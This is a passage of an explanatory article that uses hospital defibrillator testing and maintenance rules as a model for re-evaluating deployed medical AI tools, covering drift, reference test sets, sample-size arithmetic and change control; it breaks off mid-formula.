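# Hospital equipment testing and maintenance as a model for re-evaluating deployed AI systems

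## How hospitals test equipment and what changes in AI after release

Hospitals depend on machines that can injure or kill a patient when they fail, such as ventilators, infusion pumps and defibrillators. To manage that risk, staff test each machine before its first use on a patient, enter it in a register, inspect it at set intervals, and test it again after a repair. The clinical engineering department, also called healthcare technology management in the US, is responsible for this work. Its engineers and technicians select, test, maintain and retire the hospital's medical equipment.

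AI systems have no routine as settled as this one. A developer usually evaluates a model before release, often at length. But the organization that deploys the model may never test it again, even as its customers or patients, its staff's habits and the software around the model keep changing. Whether the hospital routine would help depends on what it does for a machine and what can go wrong with a model after release.

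Testing and maintaining hospital equipment is a big job. *The digitization process and the evolution of Clinical Risk Management concept* (Verga, Viganò and colleagues, 2023) describes the clinical engineering department of the Spedali Civili hospital in Brescia, Italy, which looks after about 30,000 devices. The department writes the technical specification before a purchase, installs and tests what arrives, adds it to the inventory, maintains it (partly through an outside contractor) and handles its end of life. In the US, Stephen Grimes and Jillyan Morano wrote in the trade magazine 24x7 about Care New England, a group of four hospitals with 13,500 devices and a resident clinical engineering staff of 11. That is more than 1,200 devices per person, though outside firms service some of them. Staff with that workload can't test everything all the time, so much of their skill is in deciding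 what to test and when.

### One defibrillator from purchase to disposal

A defibrillator sends a brief, strong electric shock through the chest to stop a chaotic heart rhythm so that a normal one can take over. It may sit unused on a ward for months and then have to work within seconds. A defibrillator that lights up, charges and plays its spoken prompts may still deliver far too little energy, and the nurse holding the paddles cannot tell. Engineers call this a *hidden failure*, meaning one that users cannot notice without a special test.

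When the defibrillator arrives, clinical engineering gives it an *acceptance test*, a check at the buyer's site, before first use, that a device works as specified. The manufacturer will already have tested it at the factory, but a factory test cannot reveal damage in transit, a missing cable, or a setting that differs from those on the hospital's other defibrillators.

The device then goes into the *equipment register*. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the US public health insurance program for older people, publishes the manual inspectors use to judge American hospitals. According to CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026), a well-designed register gives each device an identification number and records its maker, model, serial number, description, location, owning department, service provider and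 date of acceptance. The device's maintenance record accompanies the entry.

Between the engineers' visits, ward staff do their own small checks. Under ZOLL's *R Series Weekly Test Quick Guide*, the user charges the defibrillator to 30 joules, lowers the setting to 20 to confirm that the device disarms itself, then charges it to 30 again and presses the shock button. If the test passes, the device prints a strip that reads "30J TEST OK". Some devices also test themselves. In Stryker's *LIFEPAK 15 Monitor/Defibrillator Performance Inspection Procedure (PIP)* (2023), the built-in user test charges the device to 10 joules and discharges it internally, so no energy reaches the connector for the patient's cable. These checks are quick and worth doing, but neither measures the shock at the strength an adult patient would get.

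For that the hospital needs a *performance inspection*, a scheduled check that a device still works within limits. The technician connects the defibrillator to an analyzer, an instrument that takes the place of the patient. One such analyzer, the QA-40M, has a built-in resistance of 50 ohms, which according to its *User & Service Manual* roughly corresponds to the impedance of the human body. The technician fires the shock into this resistance and the analyzer works out the energy. (If the voltage across a resistance R is V at some instant, the power at that instant is V²/R, and the energy in joules is that power added up over the length of the shock.)

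The test produces a number, and the manufacturer has set the acceptable range in advance, so the technician doesn't have to judge whether a reading is good enough. For the AED Pro, a portable defibrillator, ZOLL specifies test shocks of 120, 150 and 200 joules into a 50-ohm load. According to ZOLL's service manual, the 150-joule shock must measure between 122 and 166 joules. A reading of 115 joules therefore fails, even if the device charged normally and played the message that it had delivered a shock.

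The accuracy of the reading depends on the analyzer. For the LIFEPAK 15, Stryker specifies an analyzer accurate to within 2 percent, or 3 joules either way at 150 joules, and warns that some energy meters are inaccurate for biphasic shocks, in which the current reverses direction partway through. Every test instrument also needs an up-to-date calibration label from a certified facility, so the instruments are themselves tested on a schedule.

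A full defibrillator inspection covers much more than shock energy. Stryker's 91-page *LIFEPAK 35 Monitor/Defibrillator Performance Inspection Procedure (PIP)* (2024) includes tests of how long the device takes to charge to 360 joules, the output of its built-in pacemaker, and the current that leaks through parts that touch the patient. Technicians perform the tests in a fixed order during scheduled maintenance and after a repair, replacement or calibration. The inspection checklist for another model, the LIFEPAK 20e, has separate boxes for "Annual" and "Post-Repair" but lists the same tests for both.

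Hospitals replace some parts before they fail. Batteries lose capacity with age, so a hospital may replace them on a schedule. For the LIFEPAK 15 defibrillator, Stryker also schedules replacement of the metal pins that connect the battery to the device. If the defibrillator fails any test, the technician corrects the fault and then repeats the whole inspection, because a repair can disturb something that worked before.

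CMS expects a hospital that sets its own maintenance schedules to have a process for removing equipment from service when it is no longer safe or no longer worth repairing. The international standard for this kind of maintenance program is ISO's *Medical device maintenance management programme for healthcare delivery organizations (HDO)* (2026). Under ISO's 2025 final draft, the hospital keeps a device's records for at least two years after decommissioning it.

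### Maintenance that prevents failures and inspection that finds them

Technicians often replace a defibrillator's battery and measure its shock on the same visit, and many hospitals file both jobs under "PM", for preventive maintenance. But only replacing the battery is *preventive maintenance*, which is work done at set intervals to prevent failure. Measuring the shock is a performance inspection, which shows whether the device works but doesn't change it. If the defibrillator lost half its output in March and the technician comes once a year, in December, the inspection will find the failure but won't have helped anyone who needed a shock in between.

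WHO's *Medical equipment maintenance programme overview* (2011) distinguishes performance inspections, which ensure that equipment operates correctly, from preventive maintenance, which aims to extend its life and reduce its failure rate. WHO also treats safety inspections, which check that the equipment is safe for patients and operators, as a separate category. Stryker, however, includes its performance inspection in the preventive maintenance routine, and ISO's draft defines preventive maintenance as a planned program of tasks to ensure that devices operate to specification, which is broad enough to cover both.

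Nor does all maintenance follow the calendar. CMS describes four strategies and illustrates each of them with a battery:

| Strategy | When the hospital replaces the battery |
|---|---|
| Preventive (time-based) | Every year, or after a set number of uses or hours, whatever its condition |
| Predictive (condition-based) | When past monitoring of capacity suggests it is due, which might be a year later than the maker recommends |
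| Reactive (run to failure) | After it fails, if a failure would do little harm and a spare is at hand |
| Reliability-centered | More often in an ambulance than at a nursing station, because the ambulance's defibrillator gets more use and charges from an unstable supply |

People who propose to "maintain" a deployed AI model often mean testing it again, which is inspection rather than maintenance. The closest equivalent to replacing a device's battery would be retraining the model on recent data, which is a much bigger intervention and can introduce new faults.

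### The American rule on maintenance schedules

Manufacturers recommend how often hospitals should test and maintain their equipment. American clinical engineers and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) disagreed for a while over whether a hospital could choose a different interval. Hospitals must meet CMS's conditions to receive Medicare payments, and inspectors called surveyors visit to check. In December 2011, CMS proposed strict guidelines on following manufacturers' recommendations. When it relaxed them two years later, the profession "breathed a collective sigh of relief", John Bethune reported in 24x7.

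CMS relaxed the rule in letter 14-07 to surveyors, dated December 20, 2013. According to CMS's *Hospital Equipment Maintenance Requirements* (2013), a hospital may adjust the frequency and content of maintenance, inspection and testing if qualified staff have assessed the risk. CMS calls this an Alternate Equipment Management (AEM) program. The hospital must document the program and strictly follow the schedule it sets. Otherwise, it can follow the manufacturer's recommendations and keep records to prove it.

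Hospitals must keep some equipment on the manufacturer's maintenance schedule: imaging and radiologic equipment, medical lasers, new equipment without enough maintenance history, and anything else for which another law or Medicare condition requires it. George Mills, then director of engineering at the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, explained two of these categories at a conference in June 2014, according to 24x7. He said CMS had told him that all ultrasonic devices count as imaging equipment, although they emit no radiation. He defined "new" equipment as equipment about which no knowledge was available from hospital records, recognized public data or vendors. Under that definition, a model with a long record at other hospitals would not count as new when it arrived.

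The rule excludes new equipment because a hospital needs a failure history to justify a longer interval, and new equipment has none. This exclusion would fit AI worse than any other part of the rule. If a developer replaces a model every few months, the model might never collect enough history to stop being new.

For equipment that does qualify, the hospital assesses the risk by considering what would happen if the device failed where it is used. CMS's *Revised State Operations Manual (SOM) Hospital Appendix A* (2014), the manual text that put the letter into force, gives the example of a slightly miscalibrated scale, which might pose little risk in an adult outpatient clinic but could have very serious consequences in a neonatal intensive care unit. The hospital also considers how many patients a fault would affect, whether a backup is available, and how often identical or similar devices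 have failed. For very low-risk equipment, CMS accepts an interval as loose as "every 12 – 24 months", or a periodic sweep in which staff sample a department's equipment and ask its operators whether it works. Surveyors give most of their attention to "critical" equipment, whose failure could seriously injure or kill someone.

This flexibility saved hospitals much work. Grimes and Morano wrote in 24x7 that without it, Care New England's support costs and clinical engineering staff would probably have had to double. They analyzed several years of service history and concluded that about 60 percent of the devices could be taken off the manufacturer's schedule with no loss of safety. The other 40 percent either fell under an exclusion or had a service history that did not support the change. This was the engineers' own estimate, and Grimes worked for the contractor that ran the department. The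 failure records behind such estimates need closer examination than is possible in a magazine article. The same rule added work, because hospitals could no longer leave low-risk devices off the register.

In 2026, hospitals can still choose between the manufacturer's schedule and a documented alternative, with the same exclusions. CMS reissued the text on March 20, 2026, describing its updates as technical corrections and clarifications. The new text replaces the 2014 "must" with "should" in the passages on testing equipment before initial use and after major repairs or upgrades, documenting an AEM program, and keeping new equipment to the manufacturer's schedule. This probably changes little in practice, because the regulation itself and the general instruction to inspect, test and maintain all equipment still use "must".

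The Joint Commission, whose accreditation CMS accepts as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions, reorganized its standards at the start of 2026. Michael Bernstein, one of its surveyors, explains the changes to clinical engineers in *Joint Commission 2026 Physical Environment Standards* (2026). Fourteen separate requirements, including the written inventory, the list of high-risk equipment and the inspection on arrival, now fall under a single sentence: "The hospital maintains essential equipment in safe operating condition." That sentence is rather vague for a technician to follow. A note in the Joint Commission's *Requirement Revisions Related to NFPA Codes and CMS CoPs* (2026), in effect since March 1, makes it somewhat more specific by requiring hospitals to document inspection, testing and maintenance according to either the manufacturer's recommendations or their AEM program.

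The Joint Commission's publishing arm, Joint Commission Resources, told hospitals that the requirements had been renumbered and streamlined but had not changed. That is nearly right, but Bernstein lists two deletions: the written plan for managing medical equipment and a requirement for routine quality control of CT, MRI and nuclear medicine images. A medical physicist still has to evaluate those machines every year. 24x7's *AAMI Releases New AEM Standard* reports that the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for the field, has set minimum requirements for an AEM program in its EQ103 standard.

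Accredited hospitals still sometimes fail to follow equipment practices that are decades old. Bernstein ranked the equipment failings that Joint Commission surveyors recorded most often in 2025. Misuse of power strips came first, and overdue maintenance on low-risk devices came second. Overdue maintenance on high-risk devices came fourth, and included hospitals whose own reports showed less than 100 percent of scheduled maintenance done. Further down were devices missing from the inventory and devices in use with no documented inspection on arrival, such as a breathing machine for sleep apnea. The ranking doesn't measure how common any of these failings were.

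### What can change around a released AI system

A defibrillator that delivered 150 joules when tested last year may deliver 115 this year because a component has aged or a contact has corroded. This is *wear*, the physical deterioration of a device through use or age. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers with software around it, and the numbers, left alone, do not change after release. Yet a deployed AI system can still get worse or better at its task over time, a change usually called *drift*, whatever the cause. Drift has four possible sources.

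A model's inputs can change after release. Suppose a hospital uses a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, then replaces its X-ray machines with another maker's, which produce images with a different contrast. The disease is the same and a radiologist recognizes it as easily as before, but the model now receives images unlike those it was trained on. In statistical notation, with *x* for the input and *y* for the right answer, the distribution of inputs P(*x*) has changed, while P(*y*|*x*), the probability of each answer given the input, has not.

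The relation between inputs and right answers, P(*y*|*x*), can change after a model is released. For a model that estimates the likely cause of a fever and a dry cough, influenza was a sensible guess in the winter of 2019. By the spring of 2020, a patient with the same symptoms might well have had Covid-19, and the model's old answer would then have been wrong even though the model had not changed.

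**The model or its software can change after release.** For example, a company builds a customer-service assistant on a language model that it reaches over the internet. The model's developer swaps in a newer version under the same product name, and the assistant starts approving refunds that it used to refuse. The company's staff changed nothing, and they may not know where to look for the cause unless the company's register of AI systems records the model version. New instructions to the model or a newly attached search tool can have the same effect.

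The way people use a model can change after release. For example, radiologists at first read every scan themselves and treat the model as a second opinion. After a year of good results, some look closely only at the scans it flags. The model misses as many tumors as before, but those radiologists no longer catch them.

Most of this is easier for a technician testing a defibrillator. A 50-ohm resistance is a reasonable substitute for a patient this year and will be next year, so the technician can concentrate on the machine. With an AI system, the way people use it may have changed too, and the old test may no longer resemble the work the system does.

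Hospitals inspect a defibrillator on a set date and again after a repair, and under a predictive strategy they may also monitor its condition continuously. People disagree about which of these approaches to rely on most for AI. Some favor *scheduled re-evaluation*, which tests the deployed system at an interval fixed in advance, whether or not anyone has noticed a change. Others favor the *change-triggered test*, which is run only when the system, its inputs or its use has changed. Others prefer *continuous monitoring* of the live inputs, outputs or results, with alarms at set limits.

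## The case for testing AI on a calendar

The firmest supporters of scheduled re-evaluation work in hospital imaging departments, which already test their equipment on a schedule. Medical physicists check that scanners produce good images and that radiotherapy machines deliver the right dose, and they spend much of their time repeating the same measurements on the same machines. When AI tools began to read the images, physicists and radiologists proposed testing the tools in much the same way.

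The idea of regular testing is older than the current AI tools. *Quality assurance and training procedures for computer-aided detection and diagnosis systems* (Huo, Summers et al., 2013) made recommendations for an earlier kind of software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. *Report of AAPM Task Group 273* (Hadjiiski, Cha et al., 2023), written on behalf of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), covered acceptance testing and periodic quality assurance for AI. In May 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose work includes the medical use of radiation, published *Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy*. These guidelines ask hospitals to introduce AI systems with the same rigor as new CT or MRI scanners, and list routine performance testing among the physicist's duties. AAPM and its counterparts in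 Europe, Africa, Latin America and Australasia endorsed them.

### Why test when nothing seems wrong

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that checks each CT scan of the head for bleeding in the brain and moves suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologist's reading list. If the tool misses a bleed, the scan waits its turn. The radiologist will probably spot the bleed, perhaps two hours late, but won't think much of one missed flag, because every such tool misses some. If the tool went from missing one bleed in ten to missing one in five, a radiologist who sees a handful of bleeds a week might not notice for months. This is a hidden failure, like a defibrillator's weak shock, and a scheduled test could find it even if no one had complained.

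Radiotherapy departments score such risks by rating each way a process can fail from 1 to 10 for how often it happens (*O*), how severe the result is (*S*) and how likely it is to go undetected (*D*), then multiplying the three ratings. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024) apply this method to AI in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*. In their example, an AI system that might detect tumors on a scan, a hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 because it is rare and obvious. A wrong prediction from an unreliable model scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, twice as high as any other score in the analysis. Its detection rating is 10 because a missed tumor produces no error message. A regular test that lowered this rating to 5 would halve the risk score. The scores are expert guesses about a simplified case and assume that the hospital knows nothing about the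 model's reliability, but they suggest where testing is worth the effort.

To test an AI tool on a schedule, a hospital needs a few hundred cases with settled answers and some staff time. The alternatives require things it may not have. Testing after each change works only if someone knows about the change, and continuous monitoring requires correct answers that aren't yet available while the tool is in use. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement of five radiology societies, accept that a hospital can't calculate a tool's true accuracy in real time, although it can compare the tool's output with the radiologist's report. They also expect that a continuous monitoring system would cost too much for most institutions to build.

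A due date also makes a missed test obvious. Brady and colleagues cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly assess the accuracy of their AI tools. Probably few of them had decided against testing, but a test with no due date can go undone without ever being late.

### What the guidance asks for and what it leaves to the hospital

The fullest argument for testing AI the way hospitals test imaging equipment is *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues, 2024), a commentary in *BJR Artificial Intelligence*. Four of its 25 authors are from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US. The commentary takes American mammography as its model. By law, a US mammography facility must test its equipment on arrival and regularly afterward, keep its staff trained, and compare its readings with biopsy results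 every year. Mahmood and colleagues want hospitals to do the equivalent for AI by running an acceptance test, recording the results as a baseline, watching for changes, and periodically validating the tool again.

They divide the testing work between vendor and hospital. The vendor should supply a set of test cases, the expected performance on them and the tolerance limits. The hospital should assemble its own cases, with enough from each group of patients it treats, and may reject a tool that fails. The hospital needs its own cases because a tool that does well elsewhere can do badly there. Mahmood and colleagues cite a commercial tool for detecting brain bleeds that was less accurate on one institution's cases, partly for reasons the investigators never found.

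Staff should train on the tool before it influences any clinical decision, and keep their training up to date. The training should include cases the tool got wrong, so that users learn when to overrule it. For high-risk tools, such as those for triage or diagnosis, Mahmood and colleagues call for a rigorous assessment every year. The hospital might repeat the acceptance test on the same cases and compare the results with the baseline. It should also check whether clinicians have begun to trust the tool too much. The commentary leaves the number of cases and the pass mark to the hospital and vendor. It is an opinion piece introducing an AAPM group that will develop more detailed advice.

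The five societies, which represent radiologists in the US, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, ask for re-evaluation at least once a year, but their statement is unclear about what this involves. In the key points, they call for a yearly re-evaluation of the performance of every AI model in clinical use. In the summary just above, they ask only for a yearly review of *whether* the hospital needs to assess performance, which a committee could decide quickly. In the main text, Brady and colleagues recommend periodic testing mainly for tools that are hard to measure in real time or whose failure would not immediately endanger patients. They think continuous monitoring has significant advantages where it is feasible, so they support scheduled testing as a minimum.

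The American College of Radiology (ACR) has since produced something closer to a professional standard. At the 2026 annual meeting, its Council approved a practice parameter, meaning formal guidance for radiology practices (American College of Radiology, 2026). The ACR wrote it with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), and under the ACR's usual rule it took effect on October 1.

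Much of the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* would be familiar to a clinical engineer. The version put to the Council asks each practice to keep an inventory of its AI tools that records each tool's version, deployment date and acceptance test results. Physicians who will use a tool evaluate it on local images from a range of scanners, against criteria agreed beforehand. The practice should then monitor the tool continuously, report periodically on its accuracy and drift, and decide who has the authority to switch it off. An earlier draft asked only for some mechanism to track performance. The parameter sets no interval for the reports, no minimum number of cases and no pass mark, and the College does not intend it as a legal standard of care.

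Practices that follow similar steps can apply to become an ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI). The American College of Radiology (ACR) launched the program in 2024 and extended it to its first international sites in 2026. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026) explain in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* that the program recognizes organizations that attest to having the right processes in place, and that its criteria are "intentionally not prescriptive". Two of the three work for the ACR, and Cook chaired the committee that wrote the practice parameter. Recognition therefore shows that a department has declared a process for testing its AI, which has some value, but not that any particular tool passed a test last year.

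*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, compares monitoring to the "MOT check", the country's annual roadworthiness test for cars. But the law sets the date of an MOT, and the garage has a list of what to test and what counts as a failure. The College leaves the frequency of monitoring, the number of cases and the thresholds to each department.

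| Guidance | Repeat testing | Left to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmood and colleagues | Yearly for high-risk tools | Number of cases; pass mark, with the vendor's help; interval for other tools |
| Brady and colleagues | At least yearly, on fresh local cases | Number of cases; pass mark |
| American College of Radiology | Continuous monitoring with periodic reports | Interval; number of cases; pass mark |
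| Royal College of Radiologists | Repeated audits, more often for riskier tools | Interval; number of cases; pass mark |

A technician testing a defibrillator has an acceptable range in joules from the manufacturer. None of these documents gives a radiology department an equivalent for an AI tool, and setting one for every tool at once would be hard. The documents are also expert opinion, and none compares hospitals that tested their AI every year with hospitals that didn't.

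### Testing a scanner with water and a model with old scans

Imaging departments test their scanners on a *phantom*, an object of known composition that takes the place of the patient. For a CT scanner, the simplest phantom is a plastic cylinder filled with water. CT measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, on a scale where water is 0 and air is −1,000. The technologist puts the cylinder in the same position each time, scans it with the same settings and reads the average value near the center. If the department allows 5 units either way, a reading of 2 passes, but someone has to investigate a reading of 8. The technologist also checks how much the values vary from point to point, because a noisier image can hide small abnormalities.

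Physicists call this a constancy test. A good result shows only that the scanner still behaves as it did when the physicist accepted it, not that it can find a tumor. But the test is quick, and it is sensitive because the water stays the same. If the reading moves by more than its usual scatter, the cause must be the scanner or the way someone did the test.

For an AI model, a *reference test set* could serve the same purpose as the water. This is a fixed collection of cases with known answers, which the hospital runs again at each test. Brady and colleagues describe a version in which the hospital routinely runs a reserved set of cases through the model to look for changes on known difficult or borderline ones. For the brain-bleed tool, the hospital could collect 200 old scans with bleeds and several hundred without, have experts agree on the answers, then run every scan through the tool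 at acceptance and save its answers. A year later, staff would run the same files again and compare the answers one by one.

This comparison can be stricter than the one with water, because physical measurements always vary a little, while many imaging tools are fixed programs that should give the same answer to the same file every time. If the tool flagged 180 of the 200 bleeds at acceptance, it should flag the same 180 a year later. If it flags a different 180, something in the system has changed, even though the tool's overall accuracy on bleeds is the same.

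It helps to keep the tool's scores as well. Suppose the tool gives each scan a score from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.5. A scan whose score has fallen from 0.93 to 0.61 still gets its flag, but the developer may have installed a new version of the model, or another program may now be shrinking the images before they reach it. (A tool that writes reports with an element of chance would need several runs on each case, since its answers vary anyway.)

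Rerunning the reference set can reveal a change in the system, but not a change in the patients. Suppose the emergency department starts scanning many more people with minor head injuries, so that bleeds fall from 10 percent of scans to 5 percent, while the tool still flags 90 percent of bleeds and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other scans. Out of 1,000 scans, it used to flag 90 real bleeds and raise 45 false alarms, so two-thirds of its flags were right. Now it flags 45 real bleeds and raises about 48 false alarms, so more than half its flags are wrong, and the radiologists may well stop paying attention to them. The 200 old bleeds, run through the same software, still give exactly the same result as last year.

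Retesting on old scans also can't reveal changes in the scanner, because the scans are stored files. Test cases can also go out of date or leak to the developer, so the hospital needs fresh local cases too. Brady and colleagues want a new set for each periodic evaluation, similar in size and kind to the original. Mahmood and colleagues would rerun the old set and update it when patients, equipment or working practices change. A hospital would do well to use both. If the tool gives the same answers as before on the reference set but does worse on fresh cases, the software is probably not the cause, and staff can start by looking for changes in the patients and the scanners.

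Testing on fresh cases takes more work because someone has to establish the right answers. The Royal College of Radiologists describes two ways to do this for a tool that detects pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. In the simple audit, a reviewer looks at every chest X-ray the tool flagged and counts how many flags were right. This is manageable by hand, but it can't find the cases the tool missed. In the fuller audit, software searches all the radiology reports for mentions of pneumothorax, and an expert reviews each case where the report and the tool disagree.

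The Royal College of Radiologists notes that a department that only wants to know whether something has changed may not need to settle every disagreement between the tool and the radiologists, provided it uses the same method each time. The same reasoning applies to the water phantom. In the College's example, the rate of disagreement rises from 3 percent to 8 percent between two audits, which could prompt a closer look. By the usual statistical formula, a department would need about 325 cases in each audit to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise that large.

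### How many bleeds the test needs

The hospital accepts the brain-bleed tool after it flags 180 of 200 bleeds. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real bleeds that it flags, is 90 percent on those scans. Another 200 bleeds would have given a slightly different figure, just as 200 tosses of a coin rarely give exactly 100 heads. The standard error measures how much the figure typically varies by chance. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases it is

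√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1/200) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percentage points. The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4 points, so the tool's true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 86 to 94 percent.

Suppose that a year later the true sensitivity has fallen to 87 percent. The tool now misses 13 bleeds in every 100 instead of 10, a 30 percent increase. The hospital tests it on 200 fresh bleeds and gets, say, 174 right. That result is well within the first test's margin of error, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the tool had become less accurate or the lower score was due to chance. A standard comparison of the two tests would detect a fall of this size only about 15 percent of the time.

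The number of cases needed to do better depends on what the hospital compares the new result with. If it treats 90 percent as a fixed standard, perhaps because the vendor promised it, then only the new result is uncertain. To detect a fall from *p*₀ to *p*₁ with an 80 percent chance of success, and a 5 percent chance of declaring a change when there is none, it needs

*n* = [1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

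With *p*₀ = 0.90 and *p*₁ = 0.87, that comes to about 840 bleeds. To find out whether the tool has got worse since acceptance, the hospital has to compare two uncertain results, so it needs about 1,770 bleeds in each test.

| True sensitivity falls from 90% to | Fresh bleeds needed, against a fixed 90% standard | Bleeds needed in each test, to compare with acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 840 | 1,770 |
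| 85% | 320 | 690 |
| 80% | 90 | 200 |

A test on 200 bleeds is therefore good at catching a serious failure, such as a doubling of missed bleeds, but poor at catching a modest one. A bigger test later can't fully make up for a small one at the start. If the hospital accepted the tool on 200 bleeds, it would detect a fall from 90 to 87 percent less than a third of the time, even with unlimited new cases, because its estimate of the tool's initial performance would be too imprecise. This is a good reason to spend more on the acceptance test than seems necessary at the time.

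The hospital could instead set a stricter pass mark, such as flagging at least 176 of 200 bleeds, or 88 percent. An unchanged tool with a true sensitivity of 90 percent would then fail about one test in seven by chance, and staff would look for a fault that wasn't there. A tool whose sensitivity had fallen to 87 percent would still pass almost four times in ten.

Collecting the cases may also take a long time. If the hospital does 5,000 head scans a year and 10 percent show a bleed, it sees 500 bleeds a year and needs 20 months to collect 840. The groups that Mahmood and colleagues want hospitals to check separately are smaller still. If 20 of the 200 bleeds are in patients over 90, the margin for those patients is about 13 points either way.

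None of this affects the reference set as a check on the software. The set contains the same 200 scans each time, so the results can't vary because of which patients happened to be included, and even one changed answer is worth investigating.

### Pooling cases between hospitals

Twenty hospitals of that size would together see 840 bleeds in about a month. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that collects results from many sites. The registry covers about a dozen uses of AI, including detecting brain bleeds, and the college said in July 2026 that it was working to add the newer models that draft whole reports.

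A participating hospital sends the registry the AI tool's results, the radiologists' reports with patients' identities removed, and details such as the scanner model. A language model determines from each report whether the radiologist found a bleed. The registry calculates how often the tool and the radiologist agreed, and shows the hospital its own trend beside the national figures. Coombs and colleagues advise hospitals to review the results monthly and set thresholds that trigger an investigation. Staff can check the scans from cases where the tool and the radiologist disagreed to see which was right.

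Agreement is a weaker measure than accuracy, though. If the tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed, they agree. A radiologist who has seen the tool's answer may also be inclined to agree with it. And because most scans show no bleed, the overall rate of agreement hardly changes when the tool starts missing more bleeds. Suppose, as before, that 10 percent of scans show bleeds and the tool raises false alarms on 5 percent of the rest, and assume that the radiologists are always right. If the tool's sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent, it misses twice as many bleeds, but overall agreement falls only from 94.5 to 93.5 percent. A hospital should therefore look at the scans with bleeds separately.

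A pooled national figure can show that a new version of the tool is worse everywhere, but it may hide a problem with one hospital's scanner. To find such a problem, the hospital has to break down its own results. For example, Coombs and colleagues suggest that if a scanner software upgrade lowered the rate of agreement, staff could trace the cause by filtering the reports by scanner and software version. They expect monitoring to take the most staff time when a tool goes live and around events such as scanner upgrades and new model versions, when performance is most likely to shift.

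## The case for testing AI after each change

If an AI tool is most likely to get worse when a new version or a new scanner arrives, a hospital could test it then instead of every year. For decades, software engineers have tested programs mainly when someone changes them, because code doesn't wear out as a battery does.

Testing on fixed dates can also miss software releases or catch them late. Suppose the vendor of the brain-bleed tool releases new versions in February, June and October, and the hospital tests the tool every January. The hospital never tests the February and June versions, and it uses the October version on patients for three months before testing it. Testing each version on arrival would take three tests a year instead of one, but the hospital would never use an untested version on patients.

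### Software doesn't wear out, but people change it

The FDA made this argument about medical device software in its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which advises manufacturers on how to show that such software does its job. The FDA wrote that, unlike hardware, "software is not a physical entity and does not wear out". Software may even improve with age, as people find and remove defects. But each change can also introduce new defects, sometimes in a distant part of the program.

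The FDA analyzed 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those 242, or 79 percent, a software change made after the device first went into distribution had introduced the defect. Testing before launch, however thorough, could not have caught those defects.

The recalls involved 1990s software, mostly ordinary programs whose rules a programmer had written. The figures also leave out the changes that went well, so they don't show how often a change causes trouble. And because manufacturers recall products for faults in the products themselves, a model that got worse because a hospital's patients had changed would probably not appear among the recalls. The figures are therefore good evidence for testing after changes, but weak evidence that no other testing is needed.

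The FDA also concluded that software maintenance consists of correcting errors, improving performance and adapting the software to a changed environment, and doesn't include preventive maintenance. Retraining the brain-bleed tool to read images from a new make of scanner would be an adaptation. So the FDA's argument also covers changes outside the software, and these can trigger a test if someone notices them. The delivery of a new scanner can prompt a test, but a slow rise in the average age of the patients has no date to prompt one.

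Most of the 2002 guidance, which was never binding, still stands. In February 2026 the FDA replaced only Section 6, on software that manufacturers use to run their production and quality systems, with *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). The FDA still refers manufacturers to the 2002 guidance for software inside devices. However, that guidance cites quality rules that no longer exist in the same form. Since February 2, 2026, the FDA's quality rules have mostly consisted of a reference to ISO 13485, an international standard for device manufacturers. The FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones.

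### How change control works

*Change control* is an organization's routine for recording, testing and approving each change to a system. It begins with a version record. For the brain-bleed tool, this would list the model file, the program that resizes the images, the score above which the tool flags a scan, and the date each last changed. For a customer-service assistant, it would also list the written instructions and any attached search tools. Without this record, nobody can tell whether the system now in use is the one tested last month.

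The next step is the impact assessment, in which engineers work out what a proposed change could affect. The FDA asks for this even when the change is small. If the vendor rewords the tool's alert, engineers may only need to check the alert. Shrinking the images more to make the tool faster may take only one line of code, but it affects every scan. Impact assessment is harder for a retrained model. In an ordinary program, engineers can often trace which parts depend on the part that changed, but retraining can change every number in the model, so there may be no tests they can safely skip.

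The regression test then checks that the change hasn't broken anything that used to work. As with a reference test set, engineers rerun stored cases and compare the results with the old ones. In an ordinary program, an unexpected difference usually means a fault. But a new version of a model is supposed to give some different answers, so people have to decide which differences to accept.

Suppose the old version of the brain-bleed tool flagged 180 of the hospital's 200 stored bleeds and the new one flags 184. Staff compare the versions case by case and find that the new one catches 10 bleeds that the old one missed, and misses 6 that the old one caught. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 45 percent of the time, so the hospital can't conclude that the new version is better. Staff should also look at the 6 newly missed bleeds. If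 all of them are small and close to the skull, the new version may have a weakness that the total doesn't show.

Running both versions on the same scans makes the test more sensitive, because the luck of which patients are in the sample affects both versions alike. Let *b* be the share of bleeds that only the old version flags, and *c* the share that only the new version flags. For the same 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as in the earlier calculations, the hospital needs

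*n* = [1.96√(*b* + *c*) + 0.84√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)]² / (*b* − *c*)²

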